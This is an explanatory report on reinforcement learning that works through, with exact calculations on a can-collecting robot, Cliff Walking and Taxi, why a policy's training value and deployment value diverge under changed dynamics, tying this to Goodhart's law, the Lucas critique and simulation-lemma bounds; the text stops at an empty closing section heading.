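# Goodhart's law under changed dynamics: why a policy's value in training and in deployment diverge

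## What are a policy's training value and deployment value?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions that earn as much reward as possible. Everything the agent interacts with is its environment. Engineers often train an agent in one environment, such as a simulator, and then use it in another, such as a warehouse. The two seldom behave in the same way, so a policy, which is the agent's rule for choosing actions, may score well in training and badly in deployment. This can happen even if the engineers rewarded the right thing in training and found the best policy for that environment. One way to understand the problem is through Goodhart's law, a maxim from monetary economics about statistical relationships that fail once someone relies on them for control.

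### The basic vocabulary

One small example illustrates all the definitions. It is a simplified version of the recycling robot from the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), with invented numbers.

A robot collects empty cans in an office building. At each step its battery is in one of two *states*, charged or flat. While charged, the robot has three *actions*. It can search the corridor, which yields 3 cans, search the basement, which yields 4, or wait in the lobby for people to bring cans, which yields 1. Each can is one unit of *reward*. Searching the corridor drains the battery 25% of the time, searching the basement drains it 50% of the time, and waiting never drains it. Once the battery is flat, the robot stays where it is and collects nothing more.

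Those percentages are the *dynamics*, the probabilities of each next state given the present state and action. Many papers call them the "transition kernel". In the standard formalism, the Markov decision process, these probabilities don't depend on earlier states or actions. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on how one describes the state. If the battery's age affects how fast it drains, the state has to include its age.

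A *policy* gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Three policies are enough here: always search the corridor, always search the basement, and always wait.

The *return* is the total reward over a run. Some tasks, such as a game of chess, divide naturally into *episodes* that end, so their return can be a plain sum. The robot's task has no fixed end, so its return uses a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1. A can that the robot collects t steps from now counts as γ^t cans. With γ = 0.8, the weights are 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on, and they add up to 1/(1−γ) = 5. This sum is the *effective horizon*, roughly the number of future steps that count. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, note that an endless run can be cut off at a length of this order with little loss, because later rewards have so little weight. This is a rule of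 thumb, and for the robot the first five steps carry 67% of the total weight and the first ten carry 89%.

The *value function* V gives the expected return from a state for an agent that follows a certain policy. For the corridor policy and a charged battery, call this number v. The robot collects 3 cans now, and with probability 0.75 it is in the same position one step later. So v = 3 + 0.8 × 0.75 × v, which gives v = 3/0.4 = 7.5. (Equations of this form, with the value on both sides, are Bellman equations.) For any action that yields r cans and drains the battery with probability q, the same reasoning gives

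V = r / (0.2 + 0.8q).

The basement policy is therefore worth 4/0.6, or about 6.7, and the waiting policy is worth 1/0.2 = 5.

The second value function, Q, gives the expected return from taking some action once and following the policy afterwards. If the robot waits for one step before following the corridor policy, its expected return is 1 + 0.8 × 7.5 = 7. If it makes one trip to the basement first, its expected return is 4 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 7.5, which is also 7. Neither return exceeds 7.5, which is enough to show that the corridor policy is the best one for these dynamics. Many algorithms learn an estimate of Q and then choose the action with the highest estimate.

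A second way to calculate the 7.5 is more useful for what follows. Under the corridor policy, the chance that the robot is still running after t steps is 0.75^t. Weighted by the discount, these chances add up to 2.5 steps with a charged battery, out of a discounted total of 5. Each such step yields 3 cans, so the value is 3 × 2.5 = 7.5. Any policy's value can be calculated this way, by multiplying the reward for each state and action by the discounted number of times the policy reaches it, then adding the results. The distribution of states a policy visits depends on both the policy and the dynamics.

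### One policy, one reward, two sets of dynamics

The *training value* of a policy π, written J(π), is its expected return under the dynamics it was trained on. Its *deployment value*, J†(π), is the expected return of the same policy, with the same reward, under the dynamics of the setting where people use it. The dagger follows Qian, Storkey and He (2026), *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Both values are expectations, so an average score over a hundred test runs only estimates one or the other.

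Suppose the percentages above describe a simulator, and the real robot has a very old battery. A corridor search now drains the battery 75% of the time, and a basement search always drains it. Training selected the corridor policy, whose value in the simulator is J = 7.5. In the building, its value is J† = 3/0.8 = 3.75. The policy is the same and a corridor search still yields 3 cans, so the whole loss comes from the change in how often the robot is in each state. The expected number of searches, discounted as before, drops from 2.5 to 1.25.

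Holding the reward fixed means that the same event earns the same reward, even if the average reward for an action changes. In Sutton and Barto's original version, the robot receives −3 when its battery dies and someone has to rescue it. With an older battery the penalty is still −3, but the robot incurs it more often, so the average reward for a search goes down.

### Change in value, deployment regret and value inversion

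Discussions of this subject often run three different quantities together.

- The *change in value*, J†(π) − J(π), compares one policy with itself under two sets of dynamics.
- *Deployment regret* is the amount by which J†(π) falls below the deployment value of the best policy for the deployment dynamics. It compares different policies under one set of dynamics.
- A *value inversion* is a pair of policies that training ranks one way and deployment the other: J(π) > J(π′) but J†(π′) > J†(π). The term comes from *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which treats a preserved ranking as the natural notion of safety for a model of the environment. Whether an inversion exists depends on which policies one compares. The comparisons below cover only the robot's three simple policies.

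With the very old battery, the change in value is −3.75. The best policy is now to wait, which is worth 5, so the regret is 1.25. No policy could have avoided the other 2.5 of the loss.

The table compares this case with five others. In training, the corridor, basement and waiting policies are worth 7.5, 6.7 and 5. The robot uses the corridor policy in every row but the last.

| Deployment conditions (chance of draining: corridor, basement) | J† corridor | J† basement | J† waiting | Change in value | Regret | Inverted pairs |
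|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing battery (37.5%, 62.5%) | 6 | 5.7 | 5 | −1.5 | 0 | none |
| Very old battery (75%, 100%) | 3.75 | 4 | 5 | −3.75 | 1.25 | all three |
| Flooded basement (25%, 100%) | 7.5 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | basement and waiting |
| Shorter route to the basement (25%, 25%) | 7.5 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | corridor and basement |
| New battery (0%, 0%) | 15 | 20 | 5 | +7.5 | 5 | corridor and basement |
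| Dynamics as in training, but training stopped early at the waiting policy (25%, 50%) | 7.5 | 6.7 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | none |

A drop in value, a change in ranking and regret can each occur alone. The ageing battery lowers the robot's value, but the ranking holds and the corridor is still the best choice. The flooded basement reverses the ranking of two policies that the robot was not going to use, so no value is lost and there is no regret. In the last row, the environment did not change, but there is regret because training produced a poor policy.

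The new battery is perhaps the least intuitive case, because the policy's deployment value is twice its training value and yet its regret is the largest in the table. The regret is so large because a robot that never runs flat should be in the basement. The shorter route creates a related problem in practice, since an operator who compares the robot's daily haul with the simulator's prediction will find that they match exactly and have no hint that a better policy exists.

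Positive regret means that some other policy does better in deployment than the chosen one. If the chosen policy was the best in training, the other policy did no better there, so the two form an inverted pair unless they tied in training. But an inverted pair can exist without positive regret, as the flooded basement shows.

Regret can also be calculated step by step. With the very old battery, searching the corridor once and then waiting is worth 3 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 5 = 4, while waiting throughout is worth 5, so each search loses 1. The policy makes 1.25 searches in expectation, so its regret is 1.25. Qian and colleagues build their measure of an agent's rationality by adding up losses of this kind over the states the policy visits in deployment. They note that the deployment environment is usually unknown, so nobody can compute the measure directly. The change in value is easier to obtain,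 because an operator can estimate it once the agent is in use.

### What can change between training and deployment

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five components that can change, and the robot can illustrate each.

- **Starting states.** The simulated robot always starts with a charged battery, while the real one sometimes starts flat.
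- **Transitions.** The battery drains faster than it did in the simulator.
- **Rewards.** The building's manager decides that crushed cans count for half.
- **Observations.** A faulty gauge shows a charged battery as flat, and the robot stays put.
- **Execution of the policy.** The policy selects the corridor, but a jammed wheel takes the robot to the basement.

Changed transitions are the main subject here. A change in starting states is often milder. If one run in five starts with a flat battery, the values of all three policies fall by a fifth and their order stays the same, though with more states even this kind of change can reorder policies. A change in transitions can easily reorder policies because its effect on each policy depends on the states that policy visits.

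The line between transitions and execution is partly a matter of convention. Sutton and Barto count a robot's motors and mechanical linkages as part of the environment, because the agent cannot alter them at will. On that view, the jammed wheel also changes the transitions, because it changes where the robot is likely to end up after the command "search the corridor".

### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

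Around 1970, the Bank of England asked Charles Goodhart, one of its advisers, to work out whether the demand for money in Britain was predictable. He found a fairly stable statistical relationship. The Bank used this finding as one argument for ending direct limits on bank lending, reasoning that interest rates alone could control a predictable demand for money. The new system began in 1971, and in 1972 and 1973 lending and the broad money supply grew far faster than the relationship implied.

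In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) attributes much of the breakdown to the change of regime itself, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering better interest rates. He also noticed that in most developed countries, the relationship that failed worst was almost always the one for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its indicator. He turned this into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia, where he presented *Problems of monetary management* (1975). In its usual wording, the law is that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when "pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

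Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the law concerns genuine regularities in data, not coincidences, but that these regularities hold only under the institutions in force when the data were collected.

The economist Robert Lucas made a related argument in more formal terms. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, starts from the fact that an economic model summarises the decisions of people who are doing the best they can in their circumstances. A new government policy changes those circumstances, so people decide differently, and the model's equations change with them. One of his examples is the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. Suppose firms produce more only when inflation is higher than they expected:

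output = normal output + b × (inflation − expected inflation).

While people expect, say, 2% inflation, the data will show a stable link between higher inflation and higher output. If a government then raises inflation to 6% permanently, people come to expect 6%, the gap between actual and expected inflation returns to zero, and the extra output disappears. Lucas argued that even economists who knew the true structure exactly before the policy change could be wrong about its effects, because the change alters that structure. For the same reason, a model's success at short-term forecasting was no evidence that it could compare policies.

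In reinforcement learning under changed dynamics, the training value J is the measure. Engineers want a high deployment value J† but cannot observe it in advance, so they select for a high J and rely on policies with a high J also having a high J†. This selection is the "pressure" in Goodhart's sense. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) studies a different measure, in which agents optimise an imperfect reward function while the dynamics stay the same, whereas here the reward is correct and the dynamics differ. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways in which such a measure can fail.

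The parallel with economics is incomplete. British banks changed their behaviour because the Bank of England had changed its policy, but an old battery does not react to the robot's training. The robot's case shares with Lucas's argument only the change in the true structure. When the environment contains people, the economic mechanism can apply in full. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, model a statistician who fits a prediction rule to honest data and then applies it to people who know the rule and can alter their own data at a cost. If every item costs the same to alter, people most distort the items that the rule weights most heavily.

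## What do Cliff Walking and Taxi show when worked out by hand?

Cliff Walking and Taxi are teaching problems in which an agent moves around a grid one square at a time. Both come with Gymnasium, a free software library of reinforcement learning environments. They are somewhat larger than the can-collecting robot problem, which had two battery states and three policies, but still small enough for exact calculations. In Cliff Walking, a slip on roughly one move in 500 is enough to reverse the ranking of two routes, but in Taxi, much larger changes to the dynamics reduce the policy's value very little.

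### Two routes past a cliff

Gymnasium's *Cliff Walking* takes place on a grid of four rows and twelve columns. The agent starts at S and has to reach G. The ten squares marked C are the cliff.

```
. . . . . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . . . . .    higher route
. . . . . . . . . . . .    edge route
S C C C C C C C C C C G
```

The agent can move up, right, down or left. Each step gives a reward of −1, except that a step into the cliff gives −100 and returns the agent to S. The episode ends only when the agent reaches G, and there is no discounting.

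The *edge route* goes up once, right eleven times and down once. It takes 13 steps, so its return is −13. The *higher route* goes up twice, right eleven times and down twice, for a return of −15.

In the default version of Cliff Walking, every action moves the agent in the chosen direction, so an agent following the edge route never falls. No route is shorter, so the edge route is optimal, and a good algorithm trained in this version will find it.

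### What a slip does to each route

Suppose the floor is slightly slippery in deployment. Whenever the agent tries to move right from one of the ten columns above the cliff, it moves down instead with probability q, the *slip probability*. All other moves work as before. We describe a route by its expected *penalty*, which is its value with the minus sign removed.

On the higher route, a slip puts the agent on the edge row, and the agent then steps back up and tries again. A slip therefore costs two steps. Each of the ten moves above the cliff involves q/(1−q) slips on average before it succeeds, so the expected cost is

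higher route = 15 + 20q/(1−q).

On the edge route, a slip is a fall, and the agent has to start again. The calculation takes a few steps.

1. An attempt succeeds if all ten moves above the cliff succeed. The probability of this is s = (1−q)^10, so the agent needs 1/s attempts on average.
2. A failed attempt starts with one step up and one step right, out of the first column, where there is no cliff below. If the agent then falls on its m-th move above the cliff, it has paid for m−1 good moves and a fall. The attempt costs 2 + (m−1) + 100 = 101 + m.
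3. Each move above the cliff has probability q of ending the attempt in a fall, and the attempt as a whole has probability 1−s of ending that way. The average number of such moves per attempt must therefore be (1−s)/q. Successful attempts account for 10s of that average, which leaves (1−s)/q − 10s for the failed ones.
4. Averaged over all attempts, falls therefore add 101(1−s) + (1−s)/q − 10s per attempt. Multiplying by the 1/s attempts, and adding 13 for the crossing that finally succeeds, gives

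edge route = 13 + [101(1−s) + (1−s)/q − 10s] / s.

| Slip probability q | Chance of crossing without a fall (s) | Expected cost, edge route | Expected cost, higher route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 13 | 15 |
| 0.0019 | 98.1% | 15.04 | 15.04 |
| 0.01 | 90.4% | 24.25 | 15.2 |
| 0.1 | 34.9% | about 210 | 17.2 |

The ranking flips near q = 0.0019, and a rough estimate without the formula gives nearly the same figure. The edge route saves two steps, and a fall lowers the return by about 106, including the wasted steps, so the edge route is better only if fewer than about one crossing in 53 ends in a fall. Each crossing has ten chances to slip, so this threshold is about one slip in 530 moves.

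For any larger q, the two routes form a value inversion. At a slip probability of q = 0.01, the edge policy's value falls from −13 to −24.25. The higher route's value is about 9 better and within 0.01 of the best any policy can achieve, so the edge policy's deployment regret is also about 9.

This loss would be easy to miss in a short trial. At q = 0.01, nine crossings in ten still succeed at the first attempt and score −13. An operator who watches ten episodes has a 37% chance of seeing all ten score −13, and would then have good reason to think the edge route was still better.

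### What training got right

Training worked as intended. An agent that explored the grid thoroughly would have an exact table of Q values, including −113 for stepping down from the edge (−100 for the fall and −13 for starting again). The table would also have the correct training value for a step to the right, which never leads to a fall in training. Deployment keeps the same reward for each event and changes only how often a step to the right ends in the cliff.

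Raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000, a natural response, would not help in this example. An agent on the edge route never falls in training, so its return there is still −13 and the route is still the best. In deployment, the higher penalty makes matters worse because the ranking now flips near q = 0.0002.

The calculation for the higher route assumed that the agent steps back up after a slip, but training without slips does not favor this. The agent never visits the edge row above the cliff in training, so what its policy does there has no effect on its training value. Suppose the policy instead continues right along the edge, which is the quickest way to the goal from there under the training dynamics. Its training value is still −15, the same as if it stepped back up. But in deployment a second slip then causes a fall, and the expected value is about −15.6 at q = 0.01 and −62 at q =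 0.1, compared with −15.2 and −17.2 for the policy that steps back up.

The slip used here is milder than Gymnasium's slippery option, which is off by default. According to EnvPool's *Toy Text*, the documentation of a library that includes the same grid, this option picks each move with equal probability from the intended direction and the two directions at right angles to it. A rightward move beside the cliff then has a one-in-three chance of causing a fall. Going up is the only action there that cannot cause a fall, because its two side directions are left and right. In a university programming assignment, *Cliff Walking*, students compute the best policy with this option off and on, run both, and explain why they differ.

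### Exploration as a change in dynamics

Sutton and Barto introduced the grid in Example 6.6 of their textbook to make a point about exploration. An agent may never discover a better action if it always takes the one it rates highest, so it also takes some actions at random during training. In the example, the agent picks a random action 10% of the time (ε = 0.1), and the floor isn't slippery.

The example compares two algorithms. Both keep a table of Q values and, after each step, move one entry towards a target. They differ in the target:

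- In *Q-learning*, it is the reward just received plus the highest Q value in the next square.
- In *SARSA*, it is the reward just received plus the Q value of the action that the agent actually takes in the next square. (The name stands for state, action, reward, state, action.)

When an agent steps right along the edge, Q-learning updates the value of that step using the best next action, so the risk of a random step into the cliff never lowers it. SARSA uses the next action the agent actually takes, which is occasionally a random step into the cliff, and the value of moving along the edge then goes down.

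Over 500 episodes, Q-learning learned the values of the edge route and SARSA learned a longer, safer route through the upper part of the grid. Q-learning earned less reward per episode than SARSA during training because its agent kept falling off the cliff when it explored.

The slip formulas give a rough idea of why. A random action is one of four directions, so an exploring agent on the edge steps down 2.5% of the time. Setting q = 0.025 gives an expected cost of about 44 for the edge route and 15.5 for the higher one. These figures are approximate because random actions can also move the agent up or left. Still, 2.5% is about 13 times the slip probability at which the ranking flips.

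An agent that takes a random action 10% of the time faces the same problem as one that never explores but whose environment replaces 10% of its actions with random ones. In this sense, exploration is part of the dynamics, and turning it off at deployment changes how the chosen actions lead to outcomes. SARSA's safer route is good while exploration continues. Once exploration stops, the route takes 15 or 17 steps, depending on which row it uses, when 13 is possible, so its deployment regret is 2 or 4. The policy is too cautious because training was more dangerous than deployment. With the slippery floor, deployment was more dangerous than training, and the regret was much larger. Qian and colleagues used the same idea in their experiments with deep Q-networks (Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table). On both grids, they overrode some actions at random in training and none in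 testing.

Q-learning's advantage here depends on the agent not exploring in deployment. If the agent has to keep exploring, for instance because its surroundings keep changing, SARSA's values describe its situation better. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) gives the example of a robot that spends its whole existence learning in a dangerous place. An algorithm like SARSA will tend to keep the robot away from areas where a random action could do harm.

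Singh and colleagues also show the effect in an environment with only three states and a discount factor of 0.9. In one state, the first of two actions is worth 75.8 and the second 74.9 when the agent never explores. When half its actions are exploratory, the first is worth 58.6 and the second 58.8, so the ranking reverses. The differences are small, but they show that the ranking can reverse without a cliff. Singh and colleagues credit Sutton and Barto, and John (1994) in *When the Best Move Isn't Optimal*, with observing that exploration affects which action is best.

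The mismatch that comes from exploration is fairly easy to remove by gradually reducing ε. According to Example 6.6, both algorithms then end up on the edge route. Singh and colleagues proved a general version of this for SARSA with a table of values. Their proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state it continues to visit, while its choices approach the highest-rated action in the limit. For example, the agent can explore with a probability proportional to 1/n on the n-th visit to a state. This remedy works because engineers control the exploration rate, so it doesn't help when the mismatch comes from something they can't control in this way, such as a slippery floor.

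### Taxi and its two optional changes

In Gymnasium's *Taxi*, a taxi on a 5×5 grid has to pick up a passenger at one of four marked squares (Red, Green, Yellow or Blue) and drop them off at another. The vertical bars in the map are walls, and the taxi can drive through the colons.

```
+---------+
|R: | : :G|
| : | : : |
| : : : : |
| | : | : |
|Y| : |B: |
+---------+
```

Taxi has six actions: the four moves, pick up and drop off. A state consists of the taxi's position (25 squares), the passenger's location (one of four marked squares or inside the taxi) and the destination (one of the four marked squares), which makes 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 states. Each step earns −1, except that a correct delivery earns +20 and an illegal attempt to pick up or drop off earns −10. A move into a wall leaves the taxi where it is and still earns −1. The episode ends with the delivery, or after 200 steps under the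 usual time limit.

The task comes from *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000), which used it to test agents that break a task into subtasks, such as "get the passenger" and "drive to Green". The original rules differ slightly. The +20 came on top of the usual −1, and the passenger could start at the destination, in which case the taxi still had to pick them up and put them down.

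Dietterich also used a harder version, the "fickle taxi", with two changes to the dynamics. Gymnasium added both as options in version 1.2.0:

- **Rain.** A move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time, and 10% of the time to each side.
- **A fickle passenger.** Once the taxi has picked up the passenger and moved one square away, there is a 30% chance that the passenger changes destination.

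Dietterich's agents learned with both changes already in place, so their training and deployment dynamics were the same. Gymnasium leaves both changes off by default, so it is easy to train an agent without them and then turn them on, which creates the mismatch this report examines.

### From Red to Green, or perhaps Yellow

Suppose the taxi has just picked up a passenger at Red who wants to go to Green. A wall separates the second and third columns in the top two rows, so the taxi must go down to the middle row, across and back up, which takes 8 moves. The first move can be south or east. Either way, 7 moves remain and the return after the pick-up is 20 − 8 = 12.

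If the passenger changes the destination to Yellow after the first move, a taxi that went south is already in Yellow's column and needs 3 more moves. A taxi that went east needs 5, because a wall separates the first two columns in the bottom two rows and the taxi has to return to the first column above the wall. The returns are 16 and 14, respectively.

So south is the better first move with a fickle passenger. We can calculate how much better by assuming that a new destination is equally likely to be any of the other three squares. After either first move, Red is 1 move away and Blue is 6, so the choice makes a difference only if the destination changes to Yellow.

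| Destination after the first move | Probability | Return if first move is south | Return if first move is east |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green (no change) | 70% | 12 | 12 |
| Red | 10% | 18 | 18 |
| Yellow | 10% | 16 | 14 |
| Blue | 10% | 13 | 13 |
| Expected return | | 13.1 | 12.9 |

A policy that goes east has a regret of 0.2 from this point. Strictly speaking, the two policies don't form a value inversion, because they tie in training. Training simply cannot separate them, however long it runs and however accurate the Q values become. The choice then depends on something irrelevant, such as a small leftover error in the table or the order in which the program lists the actions. (Gymnasium numbers south before east, so a program that takes the first of several equal actions would happen to choose correctly.)

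Both expected returns are higher than the 12 the agent earned in training, because Green is the farthest of the four squares from Red and almost any change of destination shortens the trip. As with the robot's new battery, a policy can earn more in deployment than in training and still have regret.

Ties of this kind can hide larger differences. Dietterich added the fickle passenger because it penalises an agent that commits to a subtask. With a reliable passenger, a policy that always finishes a drive to Green before checking the destination again does exactly as well as one that checks after each move. But if the passenger switches to Yellow after the taxi's first move south, the committed policy drives 7 moves to Green and then 8 to Yellow, while the other policy needs 3 moves in total.

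### Why Taxi is more forgiving

In Taxi, rain sends one move in five sideways, far more often than the slips that ruined the edge route, but each mistake does little harm because there is no cliff. An intended move brings the taxi one move closer to its target, and a sideways one takes it at most one move farther away, so on average the taxi gets closer by at least 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 per move. If it always follows a shortest path from its current position, the 8-move trip from Red to Green takes at most 8/0.6 moves on average, or about 13. Rain therefore lowers this policy's expected return by at most about 5, and switching to another policy could recover no more than that. By comparison, a slip probability of 0.1 on the cliff's edge lowers the expected return by 197.

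The other reason is that training covers the situations that the changes create. Gymnasium picks each episode's starting state uniformly at random from 300 possibilities (25 taxi positions, 4 passenger locations and 3 destinations). When a passenger's destination changes from Green to Yellow, the taxi has to do something it did many times in training, with passengers whose destination was Yellow from the start. The destination is part of the state, so a well-trained policy responds to the change at once. The only thing it cannot do is prepare for the change in advance, which is worth 0.2 in the Red-to-Green case.

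The same coverage helps in the rain, because a taxi pushed one square to the side usually lands in a square from which it has already learned to drive.

This argument assumes that the agent has learned a sensible action in every state it might reach. If it hasn't, Taxi can also produce large negative returns. A taxi that drives into the same wall until the time limit earns −200, and one that spends the whole episode trying to drop its passenger at the wrong square earns −2,000.

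## How much can a given change in dynamics move a policy's value?

Cliff Walking and Taxi show that the size of a change in dynamics is a poor predictor of its effect on a policy's value. Someone who knows both sets of dynamics can calculate the effect exactly, but if only the size of the change is known, the simulation lemma gives an upper limit.

### An exact formula

Write P for the training dynamics and P† for the deployment dynamics. For one policy π, let V be its value function in training and V† its value function in deployment. PV is the average of V over the possible next states under the training dynamics, and P†V is the same average under the deployment dynamics. With r for the reward, the two Bellman equations are

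V = r + γPV and V† = r + γP†V†.

Subtracting one from the other removes r, because the reward is the same in both. Adding and subtracting γP†V then gives

V† − V = γ(P† − P)V + γP†(V† − V).

The term γ(P† − P)V is a one-step error. It measures how much the changed transition alters the expected value of the next state, if the training values hold from then on. The remaining term is the original gap again, one step later. Substituting the equation into itself over and over turns the gap into a discounted sum of one-step errors along the agent's path in deployment, which is how *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proves the result. The discount weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on add up to γ/(1−γ), so the sum is also a weighted average:

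J†(π) − J(π) = γ/(1−γ) · E[(P† − P)V].

E averages over the state-action pairs that the policy visits in deployment, giving earlier visits more weight. The formula is exact, and *MoMA* (2024), a paper on learning policies from stored data, proves it for any two sets of dynamics, even with infinitely many states.

The change in value depends on how often the policy meets the changed transitions in deployment, how much their probabilities changed, and the difference in value between the states the agent used to reach through them and the states it reaches now.

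We can check this with the can-collecting robot that has the very old battery. In training, a charged battery is worth 7.5 and a flat one is worth 0. The chance that a search drains the battery is 0.5 higher in deployment, so each search has a one-step error of −0.5 × 7.5 = −3.75 before discounting. The discounted number of searches in deployment is 1.25. With a discount factor of 0.8, the total change in value is 0.8 × 1.25 × (−3.75) = −3.75, which matches the change found earlier.

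The formula also works with visits counted in training and values taken from deployment. Jamieson states this version in matrix form in a lecture on statistical reinforcement learning at the University of Washington. For the robot it gives 0.8 × 2.5 × (−0.5 × 3.75), which is −3.75 again. Taking both the visits and the values from training does not generally give the right answer. For the robot it gives −7.5, twice the true loss. But an engineer can do this calculation before deployment for any suspected change, and it is a fair approximation when the change is small.

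### The formula on the cliff

Cliff Walking has no discounting and its episodes end, so a plain sum can replace the weighted average. Each state and action contributes its expected number of visits in deployment times (P† − P)V. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) splits the change in value step by step in the same way for episodes of fixed length. In Cliff Walking, the −100 reward depends on where the agent lands, so the rewards no longer cancel, and the reward for each landing must be added to the value of landing there.

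Take the edge route at q = 0.01. From the m-th square above the cliff, a successful step right is worth −(12−m) in training and a fall is worth −113, so the stake is 101 + m. It runs from 102 at the first of these squares to 111 at the last, and averages 106.4 over the agent's visits. The agent makes 10.57 moves above the cliff per episode, slightly more than ten because it sometimes has to start again. The loss is

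10.57 × 0.01 × 106.4 = 11.25,

which is the drop from −13 to −24.25.

On the higher route, the agent makes 10.10 moves above the cliff, each with the same 1% chance of a slip, and each slip adds two steps. The loss is 10.10 × 0.01 × 2 = 0.20. The agent meets the changed transitions about equally often on both routes, and the probabilities change by the same amount, so almost all of the difference between 11.25 and 0.20 comes from how much a slip reduces the return.

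The policy that takes the higher route but continues along the edge after a slip shows why the formula counts visits in deployment. In training, the edge square below the agent has the same value as the square it was aiming for, because from there the agent has one more step to make to the right but one fewer down. By the training values, a first slip therefore causes no loss, and an engineer who used only training visits and training values would predict none. In deployment, the agent makes about 0.52 moves per episode above the cliff on the edge row, where a fall lowers the return by about 110. The loss is 0.52 × 0.01 × 110, or about 0.57. Because a fall takes two slips, this loss grows roughly with the square of q.

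### The simulation lemma

Usually nobody knows P† in full. Suppose an engineer knows only that, for every state and action, the total variation distance between the two distributions of next states is at most δ. For the slippery cliff, δ equals q, and for Taxi in the rain, it is 0.2. Suppose also that every reward lies between 0 and 1, so every value lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ).

Two distributions at a distance of δ agree on at least 1−δ of their probability. At worst, the other δ moves from the most valuable state to the least valuable one, so (P† − P)V is at most δ/(1−γ) in size. Putting this into the exact formula gives the simulation lemma:

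|J†(π) − J(π)| ≤ γδ/(1−γ)².

The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), appears twice because the errors recur over that many steps and each error can change the policy's value by up to that many steps' worth of reward. For rewards with a wider range, the bound grows in proportion to the range.

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) introduced the lemma to determine when an agent building a model of an unknown environment has tried the actions in a state often enough to rely on its estimates. This version limits the error in each individual transition probability and compares returns over a fixed number of steps. The permitted error is inversely proportional to the square of the number of states. Later researchers restated the lemma in terms of whole distributions, which removes the number of states from the bound.

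The usual proof overestimates how errors build up. It counts a fresh error of δ at every step, so after 1/δ steps it has counted more than all the probability there is. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, avoid this by tracking how much the two distributions of states still overlap. At each step, at least a fraction 1−δ of the overlap survives, so after t steps the distributions share at least (1−δ)^t. Expected rewards at that step can differ only on the part they don't share, and therefore by at most 1 − (1−δ)^t. Adding up these differences with their discounts gives

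|J†(π) − J(π)| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−δ)) = γδ / [(1−γ)(1−γ(1−δ))].

For δ = 0.01, the two bounds compare as follows.

| Discount factor γ | Largest possible value | Classical bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

The bounds nearly agree when δ is small compared with 1−γ. At γ = 0.99, the classical bound is twice the tight one and rules out almost nothing. At γ = 0.999, it is ten times the largest value the policy could have.

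Lobel and Parr also show, with a two-state environment, that no smaller bound can hold in general. One state gives a reward of 1 per step and the other gives none. In training, the agent never leaves the state it is in. In deployment, it moves from the rewarding state to the other with probability δ per step and never returns, like the can-collecting robot if its battery never drained in the simulator but sometimes drained in the building. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the value of the rewarding state falls from 100 to 50.3. The change has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from γ to γ(1−δ), because a permanent stop and a discount both remove a fixed fraction of the remaining reward at every step.

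For an undiscounted task of H steps, Lobel and Parr's method gives a bound of H − [1 − (1−δ)^H]/δ. With 100 steps and δ = 0.01, the bound is 36.6 out of a possible 100.

### From a change in value to regret

The simulation lemma limits how far one policy's value can move. It also limits deployment regret, which compares two policies. Let π be the best policy in training and π* the best in deployment, and let B be either of the bounds above. The regret of π is

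J†(π*) − J†(π) = [J†(π*) − J(π*)] + [J(π*) − J(π)] + [J(π) − J†(π)].

Each outer bracket is the difference in one policy's value between the two sets of dynamics, so it cannot exceed B. The middle bracket cannot be positive, because π was the best policy in training. The regret is therefore at most 2B. For δ = 0.01, the tight bound limits regret to 1.65 at γ = 0.9, but only to 99.5 at γ = 0.99, where the largest possible regret is 100.

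An invented example shows that regret can reach 2B. An agent with γ = 0.9 repeatedly chooses between two levers. Each pull of the left lever gives no reward but has a 1% chance of moving the agent permanently to a room that gives a reward of 1 per step. Each pull of the right lever gives a reward of 0.09 but has a 1% chance of moving the agent permanently to a room that gives no reward. In training, always pulling left and always pulling right tie for the best value, 0.83. In deployment the rooms are swapped, so the left lever now leads to the room with no reward. Always pulling left is then worth 0, and always pulling right is worth 1.65. An agent that settled on the left lever has a regret of 1.65, half from the fall in its own policy's value and half from the equal rise in the alternative's.

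The same breakdown accounts for the edge route's regret on the cliff at q = 0.01. The edge route's value exceeds the higher route's by 2 in training. Moving to deployment lowers the edge route's value by 11.25 and the higher route's by 0.20, which leaves the edge route 9.05 behind.

It also follows that if one policy's value is more than 2B higher than another's in training, it is still higher in deployment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses the tight bound in this way to calculate a "safe horizon", the longest effective horizon that rules out inversions above a chosen size.

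### What the bounds leave out

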